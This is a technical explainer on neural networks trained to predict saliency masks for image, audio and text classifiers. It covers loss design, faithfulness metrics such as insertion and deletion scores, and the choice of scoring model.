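# Explainer networks that predict saliency masks in one pass

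## What is a saliency mask, and why train a network to predict it?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class, say 0.92 for "seal" and 0.03 for "otter", without explaining them. A saliency mask assigns a number to each pixel to mark the parts of the picture that the classifier's answer depends on. An explainer network is a second neural network trained to produce these masks. It can produce a mask for any picture in a single pass, while other methods work out each mask from scratch.

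People want these masks mostly because a classifier can be right for the wrong reason. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow. A classifier could then score perfectly on polar bears just by detecting snow. A mask that covered the snow and left out the bear would reveal this, but the classifier's accuracy would not. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give a real example in *RISE*. They asked why ResNet-50, a standard network, found a cow in a photograph of sheep, and their map put the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep.

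### Masks and masked inputs

Call the classifier under study the target classifier, f. Its training is over and its weights stay fixed. A mask m holds a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (shown) for each pixel of the image x. Since f accepts only complete images, something has to stand where the hidden pixels were. With a for this replacement content, the masked input is

x·m + a·(1 − m),

multiplied pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the original pixel stays, where m is 0 the replacement takes over, and values in between blend the two. For text or patient records, a is usually a special token that means "missing".

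The choice of a matters because it can leave evidence in the image or add some. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image, and all three can have these effects. Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a region with green may raise the probability f gives to "giraffe", because the green resembles grass. Blurring adds less evidence but can leave some behind, since a blurred seashore still looks much like a seashore.

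A mask can also fool the classifier f without showing where the evidence for a class lies. Dabkowski and Gal built one that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, but the classifier no longer recognised the cat. To prevent this, methods usually penalise rough masks, for instance by the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values (the "total variation"), or they produce the mask at low resolution and enlarge it.

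### Two questions, two regions

A mask can mark the smallest region that alone lets f classify the image with confidence, which Dabkowski and Gal call the smallest sufficient region. It can instead mark the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, which they call the smallest destroying region.

The sufficient region and the destroying region can differ, as Dabkowski and Gal show with a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is only a small part of one seal's face, including whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it must cover the evidence for every seal in the picture. If f outputs "seal" whenever face A or face B is visible, then A alone is sufficient, but both faces must be removed to destroy the answer. If f output "seal" only when both faces were visible, the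 sufficient region would be A and B together, and hiding either one would destroy the answer.

This redundancy is common enough to matter. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) cut each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the area. Some images had several such sets with no patch in common. It is unclear how many did, because the paper reports an average of nearly two per image, but its breakdown gives two or more to only 11–18% of images, depending on the search. When an image has two, a single mask for the sufficient region has to leave one out. *EXP-CAM* (2025) has a similar example, in which about 2%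 of the pixels are enough to classify one otter, and a picture of several otters yields a separate explanation for each.

"Sufficient" is also easy to misread. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, count a region as sufficient if f's top answer stays the same, whatever the confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, this gives a very small region for which ResNet-50 assigns "washbasin" a probability of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole picture. A sufficient region can also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is restored. In their ladybug photograph, adding at most twenty pixels of the original image to a sufficient region changed the top answer to "eft", a young newt, although the top answer for the full image is "ladybug".

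### Finding a mask for one image

The most direct per-input method optimises the mask itself. Fong and Vedaldi look for a destroying region by minimising the sum of the class's probability on the masked image, a penalty for the area hidden, and a penalty for roughness. They start from a blurred disc at the centre of the image. They then compute how the sum would change with each mask value (the gradient), adjust all the values slightly to lower it, and repeat this 300 times. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through f. To keep the mask from fitting quirks of the network, they optimise a coarse 28×28 grid, enlarge it, and shift it slightly at random during the optimisation. Dabkowski and Gal say such a search usually takes more than 100 iterations per image.

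RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no gradients, so it can explain a classifier whose internals are inaccessible. It draws thousands of random masks, each a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones that it enlarges to image size and shifts at random, and records the probability that f gives the class on each masked image. A pixel's importance is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask shows. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score more simply, ignoring the smoothing, as the mean prediction when the pixel is included. A pixel that makes no difference scores roughly the average over all masks rather than zero, so only differences between pixels are informative. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and each mask requires a run of f.

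### Amortization

Both methods start from scratch on each image, although the next image poses much the same problem. Amortization means training a network once to predict the solutions. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) traces the word to variational inference, a branch of statistics where researchers faced the same repeated searches. In one example from the tutorial, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while reaching the same quality without the network takes 8 seconds.

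For masks, the step is short. Let L(m; x) be the loss of mask m on image x, for instance the sum that Fong and Vedaldi minimise. A per-input method solves

minimise L(m; x) over masks m,

once for every x. Now let g be an explainer with weights θ, so that g(x; θ) is its mask for x. Training solves

minimise (1/n) · Σ L(g(xᵢ; θ); xᵢ) over weights θ,

the average loss over n training images. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, write the two problems one after the other, and almost nothing changes between them except what the minimisation runs over. Nobody has to supply correct masks, because f's response to the masked input provides the training signal; Dabkowski and Gal trained a network for image classifiers this way in 2017.

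A trained explainer network produces a mask in one forward pass. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) timed several methods on a single graphics card. On average, RISE took 12.8 seconds per image, and a method that optimises a smooth mask for each image took 4.7 seconds. Their trained explainer took 0.004 seconds, which is fast enough to explain every frame of a video.

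However, the explainer's weights are trained to minimize the average loss across images, so its mask for a particular x may have a higher loss than the best mask for that x. This difference is called the amortization gap. The explainer also can't detect the gap, since it outputs its mask without testing it on f. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is why their explainer sometimes marks the wrong area.

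The per-input mask is not necessarily the better explanation. A search that adjusts hundreds of mask values for a single image can reach a low loss by exploiting quirks of that image, and Dabkowski and Gal criticize this overfitting. An explainer has to learn patterns that work across the whole training set, which makes adversarial masks harder to learn, though not impossible.

### Faithfulness, and how to score it

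*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates two properties by which an explanation, such as a mask, can be judged: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. If f responds only to snow, a neat outline of the polar bear is plausible but unfaithful. Boxes that people have drawn around objects are therefore a poor test of faithfulness. As Petsiuk and colleagues note, scoring against these boxes penalises a map for marking the road under a car even when the classifier relied on the road to predict "car".

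*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a saliency map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Measuring how well a map does this is harder. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) express eight existing criteria in one formalism and prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the eight correspond to the two regions above. "Sufficiency" is the fall in f's score when only the marked part remains (a small fall is good), and "comprehensiveness" is the fall when the marked part is removed (a large fall is good). A mask on one of two seals does well on the first and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are mostly not measurement error, and the seal example seems to support them. A mask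 does not come with a statement of what it is meant to show, so whoever evaluates it has to decide, and the right choice depends on the use.

The most common scores in this field are the insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, records the class probability after each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. If the ranking is right, the probability drops early and the area is small. Insertion starts with a fully hidden image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

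This example uses an invented image of four equal patches, and both tests use plain grey in place of missing patches. Map A ranks the patches correctly, and map B ranks them in reverse. Each column gives the class probability after a given number of patches has been removed (deletion) or restored (insertion).

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
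| Map A, insertion | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.675 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the mean of the two neighbouring probabilities. Many papers report insertion minus deletion, which is 0.425 for map A and −0.425 for map B. Differences between real methods are much smaller. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM, a fast method that computes importance from the network's internal feature maps and gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

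Differences of that size call for some caution, because the scores depend on how one hides the pixels. When Møller and colleagues explained a network called ConvNeXt with RISE, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.267 when they replaced pixels with black and 0.198 when they used blur, although the order of the three methods they compared did not change. The two scores can also rank methods differently. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), RISE does well on insertion, while the paper's own method, HSIC, leads on deletion. According to the paper, this is because sharper maps improve the deletion score and coarser maps improve the insertion score. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the original image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from a black image. Both scores also need a full ranking of the pixels, which a mask made up mostly of zeros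 and ones does not provide.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

So far, the aim has been to explain the model f. A similar but separate question is which input features predict the true label. In the polar bear dataset, both the snow and the bear do, so a data explanation may mark either one, but a model explanation of the snow detector must mark the snow and not the bear.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) shows how the way one fills in hidden features affects Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average contribution over all orders in which one could reveal the features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. If one fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones, body mass index gets no credit, as it should when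 the model never receives it. If one fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones, body mass index gets credit because it is correlated with the features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues think both answers are legitimate. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what this particular model responded to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about the model and wants every informative gene to get credit. Others take sides. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the main complaint against the first way of filling in is that it tests the model on combinations of values that never occur, and the main complaint against the second is that it confuses association with causation.

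Work on explainer networks mixes the two aims, sometimes within one definition. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) ask for a minimal set of features that predicts the label as well as the whole input does. They allow the "true" prediction to come from either the population or a trained model. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) work with the label and the data throughout. Encoding, in their sense, occurs when the choice of features reveals more about the label than the features' values do.

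What a mask explains depends largely on which model receives the masked input during training. If that model is f, with its weights fixed, the masks are at least meant to explain f. Phang and colleagues also trained explainers against a changing pool of classifiers and generally got masks that located objects better. They warn that these masks show what any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

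## How does a network learn to draw masks without being shown any?

Most explainer networks use a method that Dabkowski and Gal published in 2017. The explainer g draws a mask, and the target classifier f then processes the image twice, once with only the marked region visible and once with only that region hidden. A loss combines the two outputs into one number, and backpropagation carries its gradient through f to the mask and then to the weights of g. Dabkowski and Gal call f a "black box", but f must be differentiable during training, so the term is accurate only afterward, when g runs without f.

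### The loss

For a picture x, a class c and a mask m, with a as the replacement content, the loss is

L(m) = λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·AV(m) − log f_c(x·m + a·(1 − m)) + λ₃·[f_c(x·(1 − m) + a·m)]^λ₄

Here f_c is the probability that f gives to class c, TV(m) is the mask's total variation, and AV(m) is its average value. The first two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The third is low when f gives c a high probability based on the region that the mask shows. It is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. The fourth is low when f gives c a low probability once that region is hidden. Dabkowski and Gal set λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

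The exponent λ₄ keeps the explainer removing evidence even when the probability is already small. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.63 with the exponent, but by only 0.045 without it.

The third term alone would produce a sufficient region, and the fourth alone would produce a destroying region. Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that is both, so in their photograph of seals it has to cover every seal.

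The published weights don't suit the published formula. AV(m) cannot exceed 1, so the area term adds at most 0.001 to the loss, while a single step from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels adds 10. With these weights, the formula would rule out sharp outlines, but the masks in the paper have them. The weights make more sense if the smoothness term is an average over pixels and the area term is a sum, so Dabkowski and Gal may have computed the loss that way.

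### The network

Drawing a mask is much like image segmentation, the task of outlining objects, so Dabkowski and Gal adapted a segmentation network called a U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the picture to a coarse grid of features. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid in steps and at each step adds the encoder's features of the same resolution, which restores fine detail. For the encoder, they used a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures and kept its weights fixed.

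At its coarsest, the encoder describes a picture of 224×224 pixels with a 7×7 grid. Each cell (i, j) holds a feature vector X_ij. The explainer also holds one learned vector C_s for each class s, the class embedding, and a filter compares the two:

Y_ij = X_ij · σ(X_ijᵀ C_s)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the features in a cell fit the requested class, σ is near 1 and they pass almost unchanged; otherwise σ is near 0 and they are nearly erased. This finds the rough location of, say, the beagle, and the decoder then works out its edges. In the embedding, similar dogs ended up close together, and so did fungi.

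The last layer outputs two numbers per position, C₀ and C₁, and the mask value is

m = |C₀| / (|C₀| + |C₁|).

For example, outputs of 3 and −1 give 0.75. The usual choice is a single number passed through σ, but Dabkowski and Gal found that this did not train properly and that the second channel helped a great deal. The mask comes out at a quarter of the picture's resolution, and simple interpolation enlarges it.

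Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate explainer for each of three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), always with ResNet-50 as the encoder. The explainer for AlexNet therefore uses features that AlexNet may not have. To check whether the masks depended on a pretrained encoder, they also trained a smaller explainer from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures. The objects were still easy to recognise in its masks, but Dabkowski and Gal show only sample pictures and give no scores.

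### Two training failures and their cures

If the explainer always receives the true class during training, it learns to ignore the class and mark the dominant object in every picture, because the correct label adds little to what the picture already shows. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class in 30% of cases and applied only the area penalty in those cases. The explainer can then lower its loss only by returning an empty mask, and it has to use the class to determine when to return one. After this training, a request for "Irish setter" on a picture without one produced no mask, and a request for "desk" produced a mask that left out the cat in the same picture.

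The drawback of this fix is that the dataset determines which labels are false, regardless of what f predicts. To understand why ResNet-50 detected a cow in the photograph of sheep, someone would ask the explainer for a "cow" mask, but training has pushed it to return an empty mask for any class absent from the picture. An explainer trained this way is probably least useful for the classifier's mistakes, which are often the reason for wanting an explanation.

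The other failure can occur when the replacement content a is always the same, because the explainer can then adapt its masks to the way the hidden parts will look. Dabkowski and Gal varied a at random, using a heavily blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half. They report that this greatly improved the masks. It also makes adversarial masks harder to learn.

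### What the first explainer achieved

Dabkowski and Gal trained each explainer on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. Once trained, it processed more than 100 pictures a second on an ordinary graphics card of the time. Their main test was object localization. They drew the tightest box around the mask values above 0.5 and counted an error unless the area it shared with a human-drawn box exceeded half of the two boxes' combined area. The explainer for ResNet-50, trained without any boxes, failed on 36.7% of pictures, close to the 34.3% for a VGG network trained on human-drawn boxes.

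For GoogLeNet, the explainer's error was 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-input masks. A fixed box in the centre of every picture had an error of 46.3%, which shows how well assuming that the object is in the middle works on ImageNet. AlexNet's explainer had a higher error than GoogLeNet's, at 39.8%, and marked larger regions. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet, a weaker classifier, needs more of the picture to classify it.

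They also proposed a score that depends more directly on the classifier f. They crop the picture to the box, enlarge the crop, and compute log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(p), where p is the probability that f assigns to the class on the crop. Lower is better. With GoogLeNet, the explainer scored 0.318, human-drawn boxes 0.284 and the central box 0.645. Unlike the localization test, this score at least tests whether f can use the region.

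### One mask for every class

In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues removed the class from the explainer's input. Their network outputs a separate mask for each class in one pass, so it produces 20 masks per image for VOC-2007, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They trained a standard segmentation network from scratch, because a pretrained one would already have learned object outlines from human annotations.

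During training they merge the masks into two. At each pixel, the target mask m takes the highest value among the masks for classes that are in the picture, and the non-target mask n does the same for all other classes. The loss is

L = L_c + λ_e·L_e + λ_a·L_a + λ_tv·L_tv.

L_c is a cross-entropy over all classes on the masked input x·m: f should find every class that is in the picture and none that is absent. L_e concerns the hidden version, x·(1 − m). If f gives class c the probability p̃_c there, and there are C classes, then

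L_e = (1/C) · Σ p̃_c log p̃_c,

which is lowest when f is maximally unsure. This is stricter than the fourth term of the 2017 loss. If hiding a dog makes f confident that it sees a cat, the probability of "dog" is low and the older term is satisfied, but the entropy term is not.

L_a adds up the areas of m and n. Penalising the area of n serves the same purpose as the false labels, since it pushes the masks of absent classes towards zero. L_a also penalises the mask of each class that is present if it covers less than a minimum share of the picture or more than a maximum share. L_tv is the smoothness term.

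The masks separate the classes. When Stalder and colleagues gave VGG-16 pictures of cats from VOC-2007, it assigned "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% when only the region in the cat mask was visible, and to 6% when only the region in the dog mask was. For comparison, they trained their own network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, because they could not use the original network on pictures with several classes. With that network's cat mask the probability of "cat" stayed at 73%, but with its dog mask it was 59%, so the dog mask must have shown much of the cat. In all five classes they tested, Dabkowski and Gal's loss preserved more of the right class's probability, but with larger masks.

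Stalder and colleagues also merged the masks of all the classes in each picture and compared the result with human outlines. The table gives pixel accuracy and overlap (shared area divided by combined area) in percent for two of their four combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16: accuracy | VOC, VGG-16: overlap | COCO, ResNet-50: accuracy | COCO, ResNet-50: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
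| Hides everything | 66.3 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.0 |
| Shows everything | 33.7 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.5 | 28.8 | 67.3 | 24.8 |
| RISE | 57.0 | 28.6 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| 2017 loss, new network | 59.6 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 30.8 |
| Per-class explainer | 74.6 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 27.4 |

On VOC, the per-class explainer has the best accuracy, but the older loss gives slightly better overlap with the human outlines. The results are worse on COCO-2014, a larger collection with more cluttered scenes. With ResNet-50, an empty mask is more accurate there than any of the methods, and a mask that shows the whole picture overlaps better with the human outlines than the per-class explainer's masks do. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that ResNet-50 was harder to explain on COCO than VGG-16, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate.

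A faithful mask can score badly here. In pictures of trains, the explainer and the competing methods all marked the tracks as well, probably because the classifier had learned to associate tracks with trains. In one picture of a horse, the explainer also marked the bars beneath the animal, but most of the other methods did not. The classifier may really use the bars, or the explainer may have made an error, and we can't tell which from the mask alone.

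### Which parts of the recipe matter

By 2020 there were many variants, and Phang and colleagues tested them by changing one choice at a time. Their explainer has only two convolutional layers. It needs no encoder of its own because it reads the internal activations of the classifier, a ResNet-50. They also withheld the class from the explainer, reasoning that people often want an explanation when they don't know the right answer, though the training loss still uses the true class. The explainer therefore draws a single mask per picture by design, whereas Dabkowski and Gal had treated it as a failure when theirs drew the same mask whatever class was requested.

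The next table shows localization errors on 50,000 held-out pictures for explainers of a fixed classifier, f. "Keep" means that f should recognise the class in the shown region. "Lose" means that f should give the class a low probability when the region is hidden, and "confuse" means that f's prediction should then be as uncertain as possible.

| Training choice | Localization error (%) |
|---|---|
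| Keep only | 39.8 |
| Lose only | 41.2 |
| Confuse only | 39.7 |
| Keep and lose | 38.0 |
| Keep and confuse | 35.7 |
| Keep and confuse, first group of layers only | 48.2 |
| Keep and confuse, last two groups of layers only | 36.1 |
| The same, hidden parts blurred | 36.2 |
| The same, hidden parts filled in by a generative network | 39.4 |
| The same generative filling, masks strictly 0 or 1 | 42.9 |

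Using both regions clearly helps, which supports Dabkowski and Gal's choice. Confusing the classifier works better than suppressing the class. The last layers of f contain nearly everything the explainer needs. Elaborate fillings did not improve localization, although one generative filling improved the score based on cropping. Phang and colleagues did not test the random alternation of backgrounds, so the 2017 claim about it rests only on Dabkowski and Gal's assertion.

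The largest remaining gain came from continuing to train the classifier alongside the explainer. On the official validation pictures, this version had an error of 35.8%, slightly better than the 36.9% of Dabkowski and Gal's 2017 explainer. The version that explains a fixed classifier f had an error of 39.7%, but the comparison is not quite fair to it because, unlike Dabkowski and Gal's explainer, it was not given the class label.

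Ten pictures per class were enough to reach an error of 38.5%, only 0.7 points higher than after equally long training on the full set. Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten pictures from each of 1,000 classes worked better than 125 from each of 100. Phang and colleagues took these results as a reason to reconsider both the methods and the metrics. If two layers can learn the task from so few examples, the test may mostly reward finding the main object, which the classifier's late layers already locate.

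Newer explainers keep much of this design. *Learn to Rank* (2026) freezes the encoder, DINOv3 (a large vision network trained without labels), and trains only a decoder and a class embedding. *EXP-CAM* changes the loss so that the masked input has to reproduce the activations in several layers of f as well as its output. A fragment that produces the right output through unusual activations therefore no longer counts as a good explanation. All of these designs still add a second model to the one under study, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this second model has to be verified too.

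### Explaining a representation instead of a class

Many vision networks no longer output classes but a representation, a list of numbers that other systems use for search or classification. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) adapted the recipe to such networks and called the result Neural Explanation Masks. Because there is no class probability to preserve, the loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the representations of the full picture and the masked one, and it penalises the area of the mask. Another term is meant to discourage half-transparent masks. It penalises similarity between the representations of the shown and hidden versions of the picture, since an object that is only partly masked influences both.

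The network under study serves as the encoder of the U-Net, and training adjusts only the decoder, which has about ten million weights. For VOC, 2,501 pictures without labels were enough to train it. Producing a mask then took 0.002 seconds, compared with 2.048 seconds for RELAX, which applies many random masks to each picture.

These masks can show how training changes which parts of an image a network depends on. In one photograph of animals, a network trained on class labels depended on the ears and face of one animal. A network trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, depended on the whole of every animal. Two other networks trained without labels also used the background.

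For the network trained on labels, 82% of the weight of the Neural Explanation Masks on VOC lay inside human-drawn boxes, against 60% for RELAX. However, RELAX was better at ranking pixels. Møller and colleagues explain that their loss produces a set of pixels rather than an order among them, so small differences between mask values mean little. They also found that the masks depend on the explainer's training data, with explainers trained on COCO drawing much denser masks than those trained on VOC.

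A network trained without labels cannot show which part of an X-ray points to a particular disease. *NEMt* (Møller, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts target labels back into the loss and adds a smoothing step to reduce artefacts. On lung radiographs and skin images, its masks were sparser than those of existing methods, put more of their weight on the relevant regions, and were several hundred times faster to produce.

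### Sound

For sound, the mask covers a spectrogram, a grid that records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, wanted explanations that people could listen to, but most audio classifiers take as input a compressed spectrogram that cannot be turned back into sound. Their explainer therefore uses the outputs of the classifier's four deepest layers to draw a mask on the uncompressed spectrogram. During training, they compress the masked spectrogram and pass it to the classifier. To make the explanation audible, they combine the uncompressed masked spectrogram with the timing information (the phase) of the original recording and convert the result into sound.

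The loss has the familiar two halves, with one important change:

λ_in · CE(f(x·m), y) − λ_out · CE(f(x·(1 − m)), y) + R(m)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when f gives y a low probability, and R(m) penalises large masks. Here y is the classifier's own top answer, whereas the image work above that uses classes sets y to the true label. If f mistakes a cat for a crying baby, a loss with the true label favours a mask that keeps whatever sound would make f answer "cat", while a loss with f's own answer favours one that keeps whatever made it answer "crying baby". Stalder and colleagues had considered using f's predictions but preferred true labels, to cover classes that f misses. They conceded that predictions may suit a classifier that often detects classes that are not present.

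Paissan and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of two everyday sounds. When given only the part the mask kept, the classifier gave the same top answer in 81% of cases, compared with 35% for an earlier explainer, Listen-to-Interpret. In recordings with added speech, the masks covered 5% of the spectrogram on average. Hiding that 5% lowered the classifier's score for its answer by 0.33, almost as much as the 0.35 drop from hiding everything. These are strong results, but the tests measure almost exactly what the loss optimises, and most of the competing methods were not trained that way.

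Fifteen listeners rated the explanations from 0 to 100, giving this method 64.0 and Listen-to-Interpret 50.8 on new mixtures. Additional training that pulled the masked sound closer to the original recording raised the rating to 67.2 but made the explanations less faithful to the classifier, as the share of unchanged answers fell from 81% to 74%.

*LMAC-TD* (2024) later produced the explanation directly as a waveform, which sounded better and was about as faithful. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to CLAP, a model that classifies a recording by comparing it with any set of written descriptions. The explainer receives a recording and a description, and its mask should preserve the similarity CLAP found between them. This explainer could also learn to ignore the description. Instead of using false labels to prevent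 this, Paissan and colleagues added a training term that makes the masked sounds for two descriptions as similar to each other as the descriptions are. Training on all of CLAP's public data took about eight hours on one graphics card.

In audio, as in images, whatever replaces a hidden part of the input is not neutral. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) notes that SpecAugment, a common training technique for audio models, fills stretches of time and frequency with zeros. A classifier trained this way has seen such gaps, which image classifiers usually have not, so findings about fillings in images may not apply to audio.

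### Text

A word cannot be blurred like part of an image, and a scaled-down copy of its vector may still be enough to identify it. DiffMask, introduced by De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, addresses both problems. It replaces each dropped token (a word or part of one) with a vector b learned together with the explainer. It draws mask values at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0, which removes the token completely, but still lets gradients through.

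Their objective has no label and fewer weights to set by hand. The explainer should keep as few tokens as possible, subject to

D(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ ε,

where x̂ is the masked input, D measures the difference between the two output distributions, and ε is a small margin. Training handles this with a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically, rising as long as the outputs differ too much.

The explainer consists of small networks that use the hidden states of f, layer by layer, to predict which tokens can be dropped. De Cao and colleagues chose this design to avoid what they call hindsight bias. They trained a model to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s, and it was right over 99% of the time, so it must have been counting. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because the model also answers "more 8s" when given only that digit. This result doesn't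 show how the model handled the full list. DiffMask's networks can drop a token only if the hidden states up to that layer already show that it is dispensable. At the first layer, they kept every digit. One layer later, after the model had combined the digits with the question, they kept all the 8s and all the 1s.

Something similar happened when BERT, a language model, was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exact search kept little more than the answer itself and discarded the question. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the names that were possible answers. The model needed 13 to 16 of its 24 layers to rule out the "Santa Clara Marriott". When De Cao and colleagues optimised the masks separately for each input, the results again resembled those of exact search.

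In these cases the best mask for the individual input is a worse explanation than the explainer's mask, so the amortization gap helps the explainer. The per-input masks no longer have to follow a rule that works across many texts, and they no longer have to depend on the hidden states. Because the per-input version removes both restrictions at once, the comparison cannot show which one had prevented the hindsight bias.

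*VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) brought the method back to pictures, where it keeps the fewest patches that leave the output distribution of a vision transformer unchanged. For large language models, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a cheaper route. A language model already computes attention weights, which indicate how strongly each of its many attention heads draws on each earlier token. Some heads are informative about what influenced an answer, and others are not. The method learns one coefficient θ per head, and the score of a passage is

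score = Σ θ_h · (attention of head h to the passage), summed over all heads h.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random passages from a set of training examples, measure how much less probable the model's answer becomes, and fit the coefficients so that the scores predict these drops. Scoring the passages for a new answer then requires no removals, because the model already computes the attention weights as it writes the answer. The scores were about as reliable as those of methods that run many removals for every answer. Using them to delete unimportant passages from the material a model had to read also improved its answers to questions.

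## Which model should score the masked input?

An explainer learns from a scoring model, which receives the masked input and returns a probability for each class. In most of the methods described so far, the scoring model was the target classifier f, with its weights fixed. It can instead be a surrogate, which is a separate network trained on randomly masked inputs, or a new predictor trained at the same time as the explainer. The choice matters because a low probability for a masked picture can mean either that the mask hid the evidence or that the scoring model handles pictures with holes badly.

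### The target classifier

Using f, the model being explained, avoids the errors a stand-in could introduce. But f was trained only on complete pictures. As Jethani and colleagues point out, masked pictures come from a different distribution, and f's training doesn't determine what it should return for them. Suppose f gives "seal" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 when a grey square covers the rock next to the seal. The model may have relied on the rock or responded to the edges of the square, and the loss is the same in either case.

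The adversarial mask that Dabkowski and Gal made for the tabby cat is an extreme case. They used the simplest kind of masking, which multiplies the picture by the mask, so the replacement content a is zero everywhere. For any a, masking changes the picture by

(a − x)·(1 − m).

If m is just below 1, the change is too faint to notice, but the mask still controls where it occurs. To a first approximation, f's score for the class (before the final conversion to probabilities) changes by

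Σ wᵢ·(aᵢ − xᵢ)·(1 − mᵢ), summed over all pixels i,

where wᵢ is the gradient of the score at pixel i. A search can lower m slightly wherever wᵢ·(aᵢ − xᵢ) is negative and leave it at 1 elsewhere, so that every change pushes the score down. A picture of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 of them. If half of these lower the score by only 0.0004 each, the score falls by 10, and the odds of "tabby cat" shrink by a factor of about 22,000. Such a mask marks thousands of scattered pixels that have little to do with where the cat is.

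The formula also shows how the usual defences work. If a is a blurred copy of the picture, a − x is close to zero in even areas, and the mask can only add blur. Dabkowski and Gal think this makes fine adversarial patterns much harder to produce. If a is a random colour with noise, a − x changes at every training step, so a pattern that works once may fail the next time. They expect this to make a reliable pattern only slightly harder to find.

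The smoothness penalty is a weak defence against faint patterns, because it squares the differences between neighbouring mask values. A pattern that switches at random between 1 and 0.95 over the whole picture adds about 125 to the total variation, while the sharp outline of a square 100 pixels wide adds 400. Low resolution is a stricter defence. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer outputs only 56×56 values, so its masks can't switch from pixel to pixel. Their two-sided loss probably helps as well. A faint pattern could erase the cat from the hidden version of the picture only if m were close to 0 almost everywhere. The shown version would then be nearly all replacement content, and f would still have to recognise a cat in it.

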